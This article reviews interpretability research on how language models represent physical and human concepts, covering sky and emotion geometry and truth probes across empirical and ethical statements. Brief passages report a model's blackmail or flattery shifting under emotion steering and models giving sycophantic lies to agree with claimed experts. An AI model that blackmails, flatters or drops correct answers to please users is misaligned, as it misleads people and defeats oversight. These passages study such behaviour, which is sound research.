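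The night sky is a clearer example of a physical concept than weekdays, since the week is a human convention for counting time. Berdnikov and Liokumovich gave seven open models (32 to 235 billion parameters) prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They kept the few directions along which the resulting vectors varied most and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a sphere. To test the map, they left each object out of the fit in turn and predicted its position from its vector.

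The map worked well in all but one model, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees at the best layers. Random guesses would typically miss by 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. The researchers also checked for a flat chart of the sky, which would separate neighbouring stars on either side of its seam, and found no sign of one.

However, the models may not need this sphere. It nearly vanished from the strongest directions when the prompts were about something else, such as a star's temperature. gpt-oss-120b, the one model in which the sphere barely appeared, still placed over 70 percent of the objects within a degree when the researchers asked it for coordinates and let it reason first. Berdnikov and Liokumovich read the activations but did not intervene on them, and they say they don't know what role the sphere plays.

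The nearest equivalent in the human domain is a map of emotions. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which is how pleasant they are, and arousal, which is how excited or calm they make a person. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) tested whether models arrange emotions the same way. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had labelled. For each pair of emotions, they trained a probe to tell the two apart from the model's activations and used the probe's accuracy as the distance between them. If the probe rarely confuses joy with anger, for example, the two are far apart on the resulting map.

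The maps looked like a V, with neutral comments near the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Psychologists would now expect this shape, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant feelings both tend to involve high arousal. Once rotated and rescaled, the maps matched people's ratings of emotion words better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The layout was slightly curved, but straight directions approximated it well.

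The V is only a small part of the geometry, though. In Gemma, the differences between the 20 emotions occupied about 17 dimensions by one measure, out of a possible 19, so most emotions were about equally far from each other. The maps also used only comments that the model had labelled correctly, which were fewer than one in five.

Another study of emotions, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), started with steering vectors for emotions such as joy and anger. The team asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word, then fitted two axes to the ratings. The emotions' positions along these axes correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and the emotions formed a rough circle, with joy opposite sadness. But because the axes were fitted to the ratings, any circle in the ratings would reappear on the axes. The study is therefore good evidence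 that the vectors contain information about valence and arousal, but weaker evidence that they naturally form a circle.

The causal evidence is better for emotions than for the sky. Choi and Weber shifted the emotional tone of a model's writing by adding directions from their probes. They also cite work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which steering along emotion directions changed how often the model used blackmail or flattery.

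Names like "circle" and "line" are also approximate. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an OpenAI embedding model arranges colours in the order of the colour wheel, and that GPT-2 arranges the years of the twentieth century along a curve. Neither shape is a clean circle or straight line. Both keep the items in order but distort the distances between them.

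### Where the shapes come from

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace such shapes to patterns in text. How often two months appear near each other depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from counts of how often words appear near each other.

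As a simplified example, suppose each of the four seasons has a score of 4 with itself, 2 with the seasons next to it, and 1 with the opposite season. The model's vectors must have dot products (multiply the matching entries and add them up) that reproduce these scores. Subtracting the average score of 2.25 leaves targets of 1.75, −0.25 and −1.25. If we place the seasons in order at the four compass points of a circle with a radius of about 1.22, the dot products are 1.5 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbours and −1.5 for opposites. These are all within 0.25 of their targets, with only two numbers per season. One number per season can't keep all four neighbouring pairs equally close and both opposite pairs far apart.

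Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence in which two months appeared together, and the circle remained. They attribute this to a hidden variable, which here would be the time of year. Presumably words such as "snow" and "harvest" still indicate where each month falls in the year.

This argument applies whether the words refer to things or people. If emotion words appeared together according to how close they are in valence and arousal, the same mathematics would give them a layout that reflects both. On this account, stars lie on a sphere because distances in the sky are distances on a sphere, and emotions lie in a V or a circle because that is how people's feelings vary. The different shapes are therefore poor evidence that the two domains have different formats. Berdnikov and Liokumovich could read the sphere with a linear map, just as Choi and Weber could read most of the V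 with straight directions.

Matching shapes would not be evidence of a shared code either. A model could represent months and emotions as circles in completely different planes, and a process that reads the first circle would then get no information from the second.

### What perpendicular directions show

Researchers often measure whether two concepts share a direction by taking the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, with temperature along (1, 0) and anger along (0, 1). The dot product is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the cosine is also zero, and the two concepts have nothing in common by this measure.

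Translating between them is still easy. As in the earlier toy model, it takes only a quarter turn. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) performs this turn, mapping (1, 0) to (0, 1).

A single neuron can also take input from both directions. Suppose a prompt describes an angry man in a hot room, with activations of 3 for temperature and 2 for anger. A neuron with weights (1, 1) adds these to get 5. If it then subtracts 4 and outputs zero for anything negative, it outputs 1. It outputs zero for a calm man in the same room, at (3, 0), and for an angry man in a cool room, at (0, 2). The neuron responds to the combination of heat and anger, and could raise the probability the model assigns to the man starting a quarrel. A calm man in a room at 5 would also activate it, but a few more neurons could fix that.

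A neuron with weights of (1, −1) would compare the two quantities instead of adding them. It could help a model judge whether Ana's fear is out of proportion to the danger of the ladder, if training had put fear and danger on suitable scales. The model wouldn't need to translate either code first, because applying the neuron's weights does the translation.

As in the toy model, a probe for one of two perpendicular directions doesn't detect the other, and removing one leaves the other unchanged. If heat and anger are perpendicular, the model also doesn't use one direction for the degree of both. So a cosine of zero is evidence for separate codes, the second reading of the claim, but it doesn't indicate whether the model can translate between those codes or use them together.

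Even as evidence for separate codes, nearly perpendicular directions need to be compared with a baseline. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√n. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Any two unrelated concepts will therefore be nearly perpendicular, even if both are physical. To argue that the domains are separate, a researcher would have to show that heat is closer to weight or brightness than to anger.

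The cosine can also change without affecting what the model does. If we leave temperature at (1, 0) but move anger from (0, 1) to (1, 1), the cosine rises from 0 to about 0.71. A neuron that used to read temperature with weights (1, 0) now needs weights (1, −1), which still give 1 for temperature and 1 − 1 = 0 for anger. If every later neuron adjusts its weights in the same way, the model computes the same answers as before. (In a real transformer, the rescaling between layers makes this adjustment less exact.) The angle therefore matters only in relation to the weights that read the two directions.

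Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Semantic Subdimensions through Disentangled Conceptual Representations*, compared physical and human concepts directly. They used 17,940 Chinese words that people had rated for how much each one involves vision, action, space, time, social life and emotion. They then took word vectors from several language models and trained a matrix to sort the coordinates into six groups, one for each kind of meaning. The matrix had to be close to a rotation, so it rearranged the information without losing much. The results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters were as follows:

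| Group of coordinates | Correlation with its own ratings | Average correlation with the other five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Action | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Space | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Time | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Social | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Emotion | 0.77 | 0.12 |

Social meaning separates most cleanly from the rest, which fits the idea of separate codes for physical and human-related concepts. But vision also separates from space, and social meaning from emotion, so there is no sign of a single large gap between the two domains. The averages don't show whether the social coordinates are more closely related to emotion than to vision. Because the researchers trained the matrix to separate the six kinds of meaning, the result shows that the separation is possible, not that the model relies on it. And since a single rotation recovers all six from the same vector, any later layer could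 in principle use them together.

### Clusters by subject

Another approach is to check whether everything about one subject sits in one region of the space. Some earlier theory predicted that a model's features would instead spread out as far from each other as possible. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find about 16,000 features in the activations of Gemma-2-2B. They then ran 50,000 documents through the model and grouped the features by how often they were active in the same stretch of text, without using their directions.

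One of the two groups covered code and mathematics, and the other covered English prose. Features in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, far more than expected by chance. With three groups, the prose features split into one group for chat and parliamentary debates and another for scientific papers.

This evidence is indirect because code and prose don't correspond to the physical and human domains. The split between conversation and scientific papers is perhaps closer, but conversations differ from papers in length and style as well as in how often they mention people. Features active in the same documents could also point in similar directions just because those documents share a style.

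Surface properties can also hide relations between concepts. Li and colleagues looked for pairs of concepts that differ in the same way, such as man and woman, and king and queen. They expected the four vectors to form a parallelogram, with the step from man to woman equal to the step from king to queen. At first they found mostly noise, and in the first layer, the direction along which the vectors differed most represented word length. Once they removed such directions, the parallel steps became much clearer. Someone who compared raw vectors for heat and anger might likewise miss a common direction because of a surface property such as spelling.

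*On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025) found a sharper split between tasks. The study compared bare equations, such as "3*1-2=?", with ordinary text in five languages and with questions that have numerical answers, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. It also included equations spelled out in words, so that a classifier could not identify arithmetic by digits alone. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear classifier distinguished language from arithmetic with perfect accuracy at every layer after the initial word vectors.

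The study's word problems require both language and arithmetic. The classifier put them on the language side at every layer, and they formed their own cluster. If the model had one region for language and another for arithmetic, we might expect word problems to start in the first and move to the second. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the model instead has many regions for arithmetic, one for each question format.

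Perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same method also perfectly separated equations written in digits from spelled-out ones, and ordinary text from questions about numbers. By that standard, "three times one" and "3*1" are as separate as arithmetic and language. The researchers also used only the vector at the end of each question, but a model that solves a word problem step by step may do most of its arithmetic later, as it writes the answer.

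A model can also use the same code in separate regions. Suppose it represents an answer of 3 as (3, 10) when the answer comes from an equation and as (3, −10) when it comes from a word problem. A classifier can separate the two kinds of question perfectly using the second number, even though the first number represents the answer in both. Researchers could check for this by training a probe to read the answers to equations and testing it on word problems. The same test would work for heat and anger. Kisako and colleagues did not run this kind of test, and they acknowledge that only causal experiments could show whether the clusters affect what the model does.

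### Less knowledge or a different code

The findings so far concern how models organize information. A model might also contain more information about one domain than the other, which would be easy to mistake for a difference in format. The most detailed comparison is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

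Xu and colleagues used two large sets of word ratings collected by psychologists. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, such as smell and touch, and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands and torso. The two sets have 4,442 words in common, including "flower" and "justice". The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human raters, but had to change one phrase because the models responded that they had no body. The revised question was how much "human beings" experience each thing.

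The models' ratings mostly agreed well with people's on the first set of qualities, called non-sensorimotor. GPT-4's pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.93 with the human average. Agreement was weaker for the senses and weakest for movement.

People also disagree with each other, so the team compared each model with individual raters. For 16 of the 28 combinations of a model and a non-sensorimotor quality, the team found no evidence that the model was less similar to a person than people were to each other. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 combinations for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4.

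The team then tested whether each model's ratings implied the same similarities between words that people see. People consider pasta, for example, more similar to noodles than to roses. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with people, the two OpenAI models scored only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor qualities, but 0.21 lower for movement. The two Google models scored more than 0.2 lower for both. The drop for the senses is therefore much less consistent across models than the drop for movement.

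The study's categories do not match the physical and human domains. Size is a physical quantity, but Xu and colleagues count it as non-sensorimotor, and on size both OpenAI models agreed with individual people more than people agreed with each other. On whether a word seems masculine or feminine, which is a social matter, three of the four models did worse than people. The questions about smell and movement are also partly about human experience. They don't test whether a model knows that copper conducts electricity or that ice floats.

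Even if models really do have a weakness on the physical side, it has two possible explanations. A model that rates "pepper" too low for smell may never have learned how strongly pepper smells, or its activations may contain that information in a code that the process for answering such questions can't use. Xu and colleagues compared only ratings, which would be the same in both cases, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

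Their results on visual training favour the first explanation, because a model that does better after training on images probably lacked information before. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. The researchers used the human ratings to measure how closely each quality is related to vision. The relation was strong for how easily people can imagine a thing, and almost zero for taste. The more visual a quality was, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relation explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 percent between PaLM and Gemini.

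However, this comparison covers only two pairs of models, and the newer model in each pair may have differed in many other ways. GPT-3.5 also had little room to improve on some of the least visual qualities, since its correlation with people on pleasantness was already 0.90. The models are now several generations old, although DeepSeek-V3, added later as a check, performed much like GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues found a contrasting pattern in word vectors. Although the vectors came from models that had learned from text, they predicted people's ratings of visual content with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for emotion and 0.76 for action. Some of the information that seems to be missing from a model's answers may therefore be present in its activations. But the comparison with Xu's results is loose because the words were Chinese, the rating questions were different, and Zhang's team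 trained its method on thousands of human ratings, whereas Xu's team asked the models directly.

A different group, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also found plenty of knowledge about objects in a model's activations in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and took the vector it produced just before naming the thing described. They used these vectors to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out, although the model had been trained only on text. The predictions were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an older kind of word vector and 33 percent for guessing.

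An older result suggests that gaps in knowledge are not limited to the physical domain. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the activations of GPT-2 XL to predict people's brain activity as they read a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The predictions were worst for passages involving emotions and social conflict and for passages in which characters interacted with their surroundings, although the evidence for the second kind was weaker (p = 0.059). Extra training on either social or physical knowledge brought the model closer to the brain data, which again suggests that it had lacked information.

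For taste, smell and movement, it seems more likely that models know less than that they fail to use what they know, since people rarely write down things like how much they use their torso. The second explanation remains possible because nobody has tested it on the same words, for example by training a probe to predict the human smell ratings from a model's activations. If the probe succeeded where the model's own answers failed, the model would contain information that its answers don't use. That would show a barrier between the model's knowledge and its answers, but it wouldn't show one between the physical and human domains.

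### Improbable and impossible events

Models seem to learn a good deal about what can happen in the physical world. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared sentences about four kinds of events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations for one sentence from those for its partner, then averaged the differences over many sentence pairs to get a direction for that contrast. These directions are similar to those other researchers have found for truth.

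In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the probability that the model assigned to each sentence, and sometimes far better. Brown University's article about the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, reports that the directions separated even improbable events from impossible ones about 85 percent of the time. The directions also reflected human uncertainty. When people judged whether someone could stay awake for five days, 53 percent said it was possible, and a simple model based on the directions predicted 67 percent. For cleaning a cloud, 5 percent said it was possible. The model based on the directions predicted 9 percent, while one based on sentence probability predicted 57 percent.

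Most of the sentences describe physical events, but one test comes close to crossing between the domains. Lepori and colleagues found their direction for nonsense using sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh", which is nonsense because a sigh is not a physical container. They then tested it on sentences such as "The laptop bought the teacher", which is nonsense because only people buy things. The direction still worked in the larger models, so they may represent both kinds of nonsense in a similar way. In smaller models it did worse than sentence probability, and the researchers concluded that those models had no single direction that reliably covered both.

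None of the sentences tests what is possible in purely human terms, such as whether someone can forgive an insult that nobody has made yet. The direction that separates impossible events from nonsense might well fail on such sentences, because it correlated mainly with how easily people could picture a sentence and with whether the sentence mentioned physical objects and places. A model that relied on it could classify a sensible sentence about forgiveness as nonsense because the sentence contains nothing to picture.

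## Whether one internal signal marks truth in every domain

"Copper conducts electricity" and "It is wrong to lie to a jury" share almost no content, but both can be true, so researchers can use truth to compare how a model represents the two domains without first matching their concepts. If the model marks true statements about physics and ethics in the same way, the two domains share at least that part of a format. Unrelated marks would be evidence for separate formats.

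Some philosophers deny that moral statements are true or false. The experiments don't depend on whether they are right, because "true" there means only that a statement matches its label, and the labels for moral statements record what people generally accept.

### Training and scoring a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers record the residual stream for each labelled statement at a chosen layer, often at the last token. The probe usually has one weight for each number in the vector, and the weighted sum, plus a constant, is the statement's score, s. Training looks for weights that make the following quantity as small as possible on average, where y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one:

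log(1 + e^(−ys))

A true statement with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the total loss, and one with a score of −2 adds 2.13. Training minimizes this total, which pushes true statements towards high scores and false ones towards low scores. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit noise. The trained weights form a vector in the same space as the activations, and researchers call this vector a truth direction.

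Most of these studies measure how well a probe works with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 4, 2 and 1, and three false ones score 3, 0 and −1. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements backwards.

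A researcher tests transfer by training a truth probe on one domain and applying it unchanged to another. Only the order of its scores within the second domain matters, so two domains can form separate clusters and still share a truth direction.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked that probes don't create the direction themselves. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

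A probe can still detect something other than truth. If it is trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France", it may learn only that the two names belong together, and then it will misjudge "Paris is not in France". *still no lie detector for llms*, a short version of a sceptical paper, reports failures of truth probes in LLaMA 30B and gives philosophical reasons for doubting that probes can read a model's beliefs. Bao and colleagues attribute failures with negation more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on every topic in the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, but the trend suggests that weaker models may have several partial signals while stronger ones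 have something closer to a single one.

### Separate signals for separate tasks

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) presents the main case for separate codes. It uses seven question sets. Natural Questions and SimpleQA cover general knowledge, TriviaQA and SQuAD include a passage to read, BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP covers simple arithmetic, and GSM8K covers harder mathematical word problems. None is about ethics, so the evidence applies to the physical and human domains only by analogy.

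Three small models answered the questions, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. For each task, the team then trained a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations at the end of the answer. Probes for the three general-knowledge sets (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA) worked on one another's tasks. The probes for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer.

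The probes' directions also differed. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had one above 0.7. Azizian and colleagues call the low values near-orthogonal, but that term is too strong, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and even 0.3 is far above the chance level of about 0.017 for the main model's 3,584 dimensions.

The team also trained probes with a different penalty, which set most of their weights to exactly zero. These sparse probes worked about as well as the originals, and their remaining weights showed which of the 3,584 numbers each probe used. For most pairs of tasks, the numbers used overlapped by less than 15 percent, but for the pairs that transferred well, the overlap was more than 30 percent.

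The overlap between sparse probes trained on two tasks can underestimate how much the tasks share, which weakens it as evidence that they have separate truth signals. Suppose two numbers in a model's internal state rise when an answer is correct, in both biology and arithmetic. A sparse probe needs only one of them. If the first is slightly clearer for biology and the second for arithmetic, the two probes will use different numbers even though both numbers carry the signal in both tasks.

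Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on that task. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better. The best weighted sum of six probes, one for each of the other tasks, also fell short, so part of what the seventh task's probe used lay outside the directions of the other six. Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models probably have several geometries of truth and that these are "irreconcilable".

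An earlier study, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), had more promising results. It used more than 40 training datasets and reports that increasing their variety improved transfer significantly, while adding more examples mattered less. Six tasks may therefore be too few to find what all tasks have in common.

### Physical facts and moral verdicts

Azizian's team asked whether a model's own answers were correct. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mostly used statements that they supplied themselves, and they included ethics. Their five kinds of truth were:

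| Kind | Example of a true item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Gravity keeps the planets in orbit around the sun. |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. |
| Ethical | "This is not wrong", said of giving a jury correct information |

The first four sets had about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. The ethical set had 4,000 short items from an existing collection of everyday moral judgements. Each item's prompt described an action, and the model's reply was either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". This format helps to separate truth from approval, because a signal that only marked good deeds would fail to mark "This is wrong" as true when the deed was bad.

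The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the kind of statement they were trained on, and they also transferred well among all five kinds. This included transfer in both directions between empirical statements and moral verdicts. The two directions are separate results because transfer can be asymmetric, as Ying and colleagues report for some of their domains.

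Of the evidence on truth probes, this comes closest to a direct test of the claim about the two domains, and it is evidence against separate codes. The test doesn't match the claim exactly, because the empirical set includes facts such as which city is the capital of France. Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and probe type with the best average transfer between their kinds of truth, so the results show how well transfer can work under favourable conditions.

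The shared signal may not be truth in the strict sense, since the probes classify "Peter Pan can fly" as true, just as they do facts about planets, even though Peter Pan does not exist. The signal might mark whatever is correct to say in the context. Both domains would still share that content, so it would work equally well as a test of format. Disputed moral questions could be more revealing. A two-class probe must label "Eating meat is wrong" either true or false, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes probes with more than two classes. If a model represents some claims as neither true nor false, moral claims may fall into that class far more often than claims about copper.

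### Lying to please

The probes failed on two other datasets. One contained sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again with a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and stated a preferred answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. For comparison, they repeated each question with the same user now preferring the model's original answer, so that the model could agree honestly. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth could hardly distinguish the sycophantic answers from the honest ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

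Some of the answers counted as lies may not be lies, because when a confident professor gives an answer, the model might come to represent that answer as the right one. A truth probe would then be correct to give it a high score. The researchers tried to limit this problem by keeping only cases in which the model was initially confident or, in another version, initially correct. Both versions gave similar results.

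In the other dataset, the prompt instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a false statement followed the instruction and the researchers counted a true one as a lie. A probe that tracked only literal truth would rank these cases backwards and score close to 0, while one that tracked only honesty would score close to 1. The score was again about 0.55, which matches neither prediction.

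The probe trained on empirical statements failed on sycophancy, doing worse there than on moral verdicts, even though the sycophancy questions were about science and mathematics. The sharpest division is therefore between ordinary statements and statements that a model makes under social pressure, rather than between knowledge of things and knowledge of people.

Part of this division comes from the later training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat assistant. In a test with somewhat different probe settings and no ethical items, transfer to sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Training can evidently separate two signals even when the subject matter stays the same.

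### What a joint probe shows

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it worked well on every one, including the sycophantic lies. They take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one domain fail to find it.

A probe trained on several domains can appear to find a general truth direction even when the model encodes truth separately in each domain. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. For physical statements, the first number is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, while the second is always 0. For moral statements, the first number is always 0, and the second is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. A probe with weights (1, 0), trained on physics, gives every moral statement a score of 0, so its AUROC on moral statements is 0.5. But a probe trained on both domains could learn the weights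 (1, 1), which give every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1.

When Azizian and colleagues added up the seven probes they had trained separately, the sum did about as well as a probe trained on all seven tasks at once, and both did nearly as well as the specialised probes. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction could be a sum of more specific ones.

The transfer between empirical and ethical statements doesn't have this weakness, because the probe was trained on only one of the two domains. In the example, such a probe would fail completely on the other. Good transfer is therefore much better evidence of a shared code than good performance by a probe trained on both domains.

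### Weighting the angle by the data

Among the pairs of probes that Ying and colleagues trained, some transferred almost perfectly even though their directions were nearly perpendicular. A probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, but for most pairs of domains the ordinary cosine was close to zero. They explain this with a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. For probes a and b it is

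(aᵀΣb) / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the test data. If Σ gives every direction the same variance and no two numbers are correlated, this is the ordinary cosine.

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a dot product of 1 − 9 = −8. Each has a length of √10, so their ordinary cosine is −8/10, or −0.80, and they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. If the two numbers they read vary independently in the data, with variances of 100 and 1, the variance-weighted dot product is 100 × 1 − 1 × 9 = 91. Each probe's weighted dot product with itself is 100 + 9 = 109, so the weighted cosine is 91/109, or 0.83.

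The probes' scores show why the second figure is more informative. A statement at (10, 1) scores 13 on the first probe and 7 on the second, while a statement at (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13. The probes weight the second coordinate with opposite signs, but it varies so little that they still sort almost everything the same way.

In the 70-billion-parameter model, each vector has 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation in the data lies along fewer than 100 directions. A probe's weights along the thousands of other directions hardly affect its scores. Those weights can be mostly noise, which can make two probes look unrelated even when their weights match along the directions that do affect their scores. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

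The 98 percent figure is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and probes that give similar scores will naturally sort the statements similarly. The measure also requires a probe trained on the second domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain without labels. It describes why transfer works but doesn't show that the model relies on the shared part.

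The weighted cosine can also explain how transfer could work in only one direction, because its variances come from the data on which the probe is tested. A physics probe tested on moral verdicts uses the variances of the moral verdicts, while the reverse test uses those of the physical statements. Suppose the variances are 100 and 1 in one dataset, and 1 and 1 in the other. For the same two probes, the weighted cosine would be 0.83 on the first dataset and −0.80 on the second.

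Perpendicular truth directions are therefore poor evidence for separate codes, and a later neuron might still combine them, as with heat and anger. This considerably weakens the evidence from the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues report. It doesn't affect the evidence from their transfer failures, which they measure with AUROC, because AUROC doesn't use angles.

### Erasing the shared part

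To separate general from specific signals, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, subtracted its direction from every activation, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this several times. The first general direction separated true from false statements in every domain with 85 to 100 percent accuracy, and later ones also did well. Next, they removed directions that only some of the domains shared. One group of these directions worked for definitional, empirical and fictional statements but not for ethical or logical ones, which suggests that empirical statements have more in common with fictional statements than with ethical ones.

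After this erasure, a new probe could still learn to recognise truth within a single domain. The remaining directions were accurate on their own domain but mostly near chance on the others. Models therefore seem to have some domain-specific truth signals, even where ordinary probes transfer well.

In a second experiment, the team erased everything that a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth. Probes could no longer recognise that kind, but probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on their own domains. However, they now transferred between only some pairs of domains. The researchers fitted a model to these results that assigned a capacity to every possible group of domains. The largest capacities went to groups of three to six domains, including one that joined ethical, definitional and logical truth. The fitting method may exaggerate the sharing, because it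 penalised each group's capacity only once, no matter how many domains used it, so one shared group incurred a smaller penalty than several separate ones.

On this evidence, the "separate codes" reading is partly right. A model can have one truth signal that covers both physical facts and morals, and another that it uses for physical facts but not for morals. Ying and colleagues call this a spectrum. It fits most of the earlier results, since a study will find whichever kind of direction it looks for, shared or domain-specific.

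### Instructions and difficulty

A failure to transfer can also have causes unrelated to domain. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the layer, the prompt and the difficulty of the statements in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used only facts about cities and arithmetic, so their evidence is indirect, but it affects how to interpret every other study of transfer.

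The probe's accuracy depended heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 on negated sentences, meaning it ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time. By the middle layers, it could tell true from false for both kinds of sentence. A researcher who looked only at an early layer would conclude that the model encodes truth in opposite ways for affirmative and negated sentences.

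Difficulty mattered even when the subject stayed the same. The hardest statements about cities required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on a version with two cities, which a model can solve without really counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the version with five. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the information was present. Similarly, probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on equations with two or three. If a probe can fail to transfer to harder statements about the same subject, then a failure to transfer between physics and ethics would be weak evidence of different formats unless the statements were equally difficult.

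The team also compared bare statements with prompts that first asked whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the two kinds of prompt gave almost perpendicular truth directions, and probes trained on bare statements sometimes failed when the same statements followed a question. But asking the question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, the average AUROC of the probe for one-operation equations on simple facts about cities rose from 0.96 to 1.0 when the question was included. The probe for two-operation equations transferred only weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it.

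Arithmetic and general knowledge therefore share a truth signal under these conditions, whereas Azizian and colleagues found that mathematics was isolated. Several differences between the studies could explain the different results. Azizian and colleagues used probes at or near the last layer to judge the model's own answers to open questions, some of which needed many steps. Poulis and colleagues used probes to judge short statements written by someone else.

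A question may help because it leads the model to work out a verdict. It may also help because the model has to prepare a word such as "yes" or "no" just before it answers, and a probe at that point could detect the coming word instead of the truth of the statement. The J-space, the activity that encodes concepts a model is ready to put into words, would then be a natural place to find the signal. But probes from prompts that asked for "true" or "false" closely aligned with probes from prompts that asked for "yes" or "no", so the signal isn't tied to one word, though it could still be a general readiness to affirm. A test of the two domains would ideally use bare statements as well as questions, and read the activations before the model begins to prepare its reply.

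### Reading a signal and steering with it

Ying and colleagues also tested whether their truth directions affect a model's output. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They added a multiple of a truth direction at layer 15 and measured how the model's preference for the correct answer changed.

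The directions for single domains raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5 percent on average (0.05 in natural log units), while the general direction lowered it by about 7 percent (−0.07). The effects were larger when the model was already confident, at about 0.10 and −0.11 in log units, and very small when it initially preferred the wrong answer. Most of the useful directions worked by making the wrong answer less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the wrong one more.

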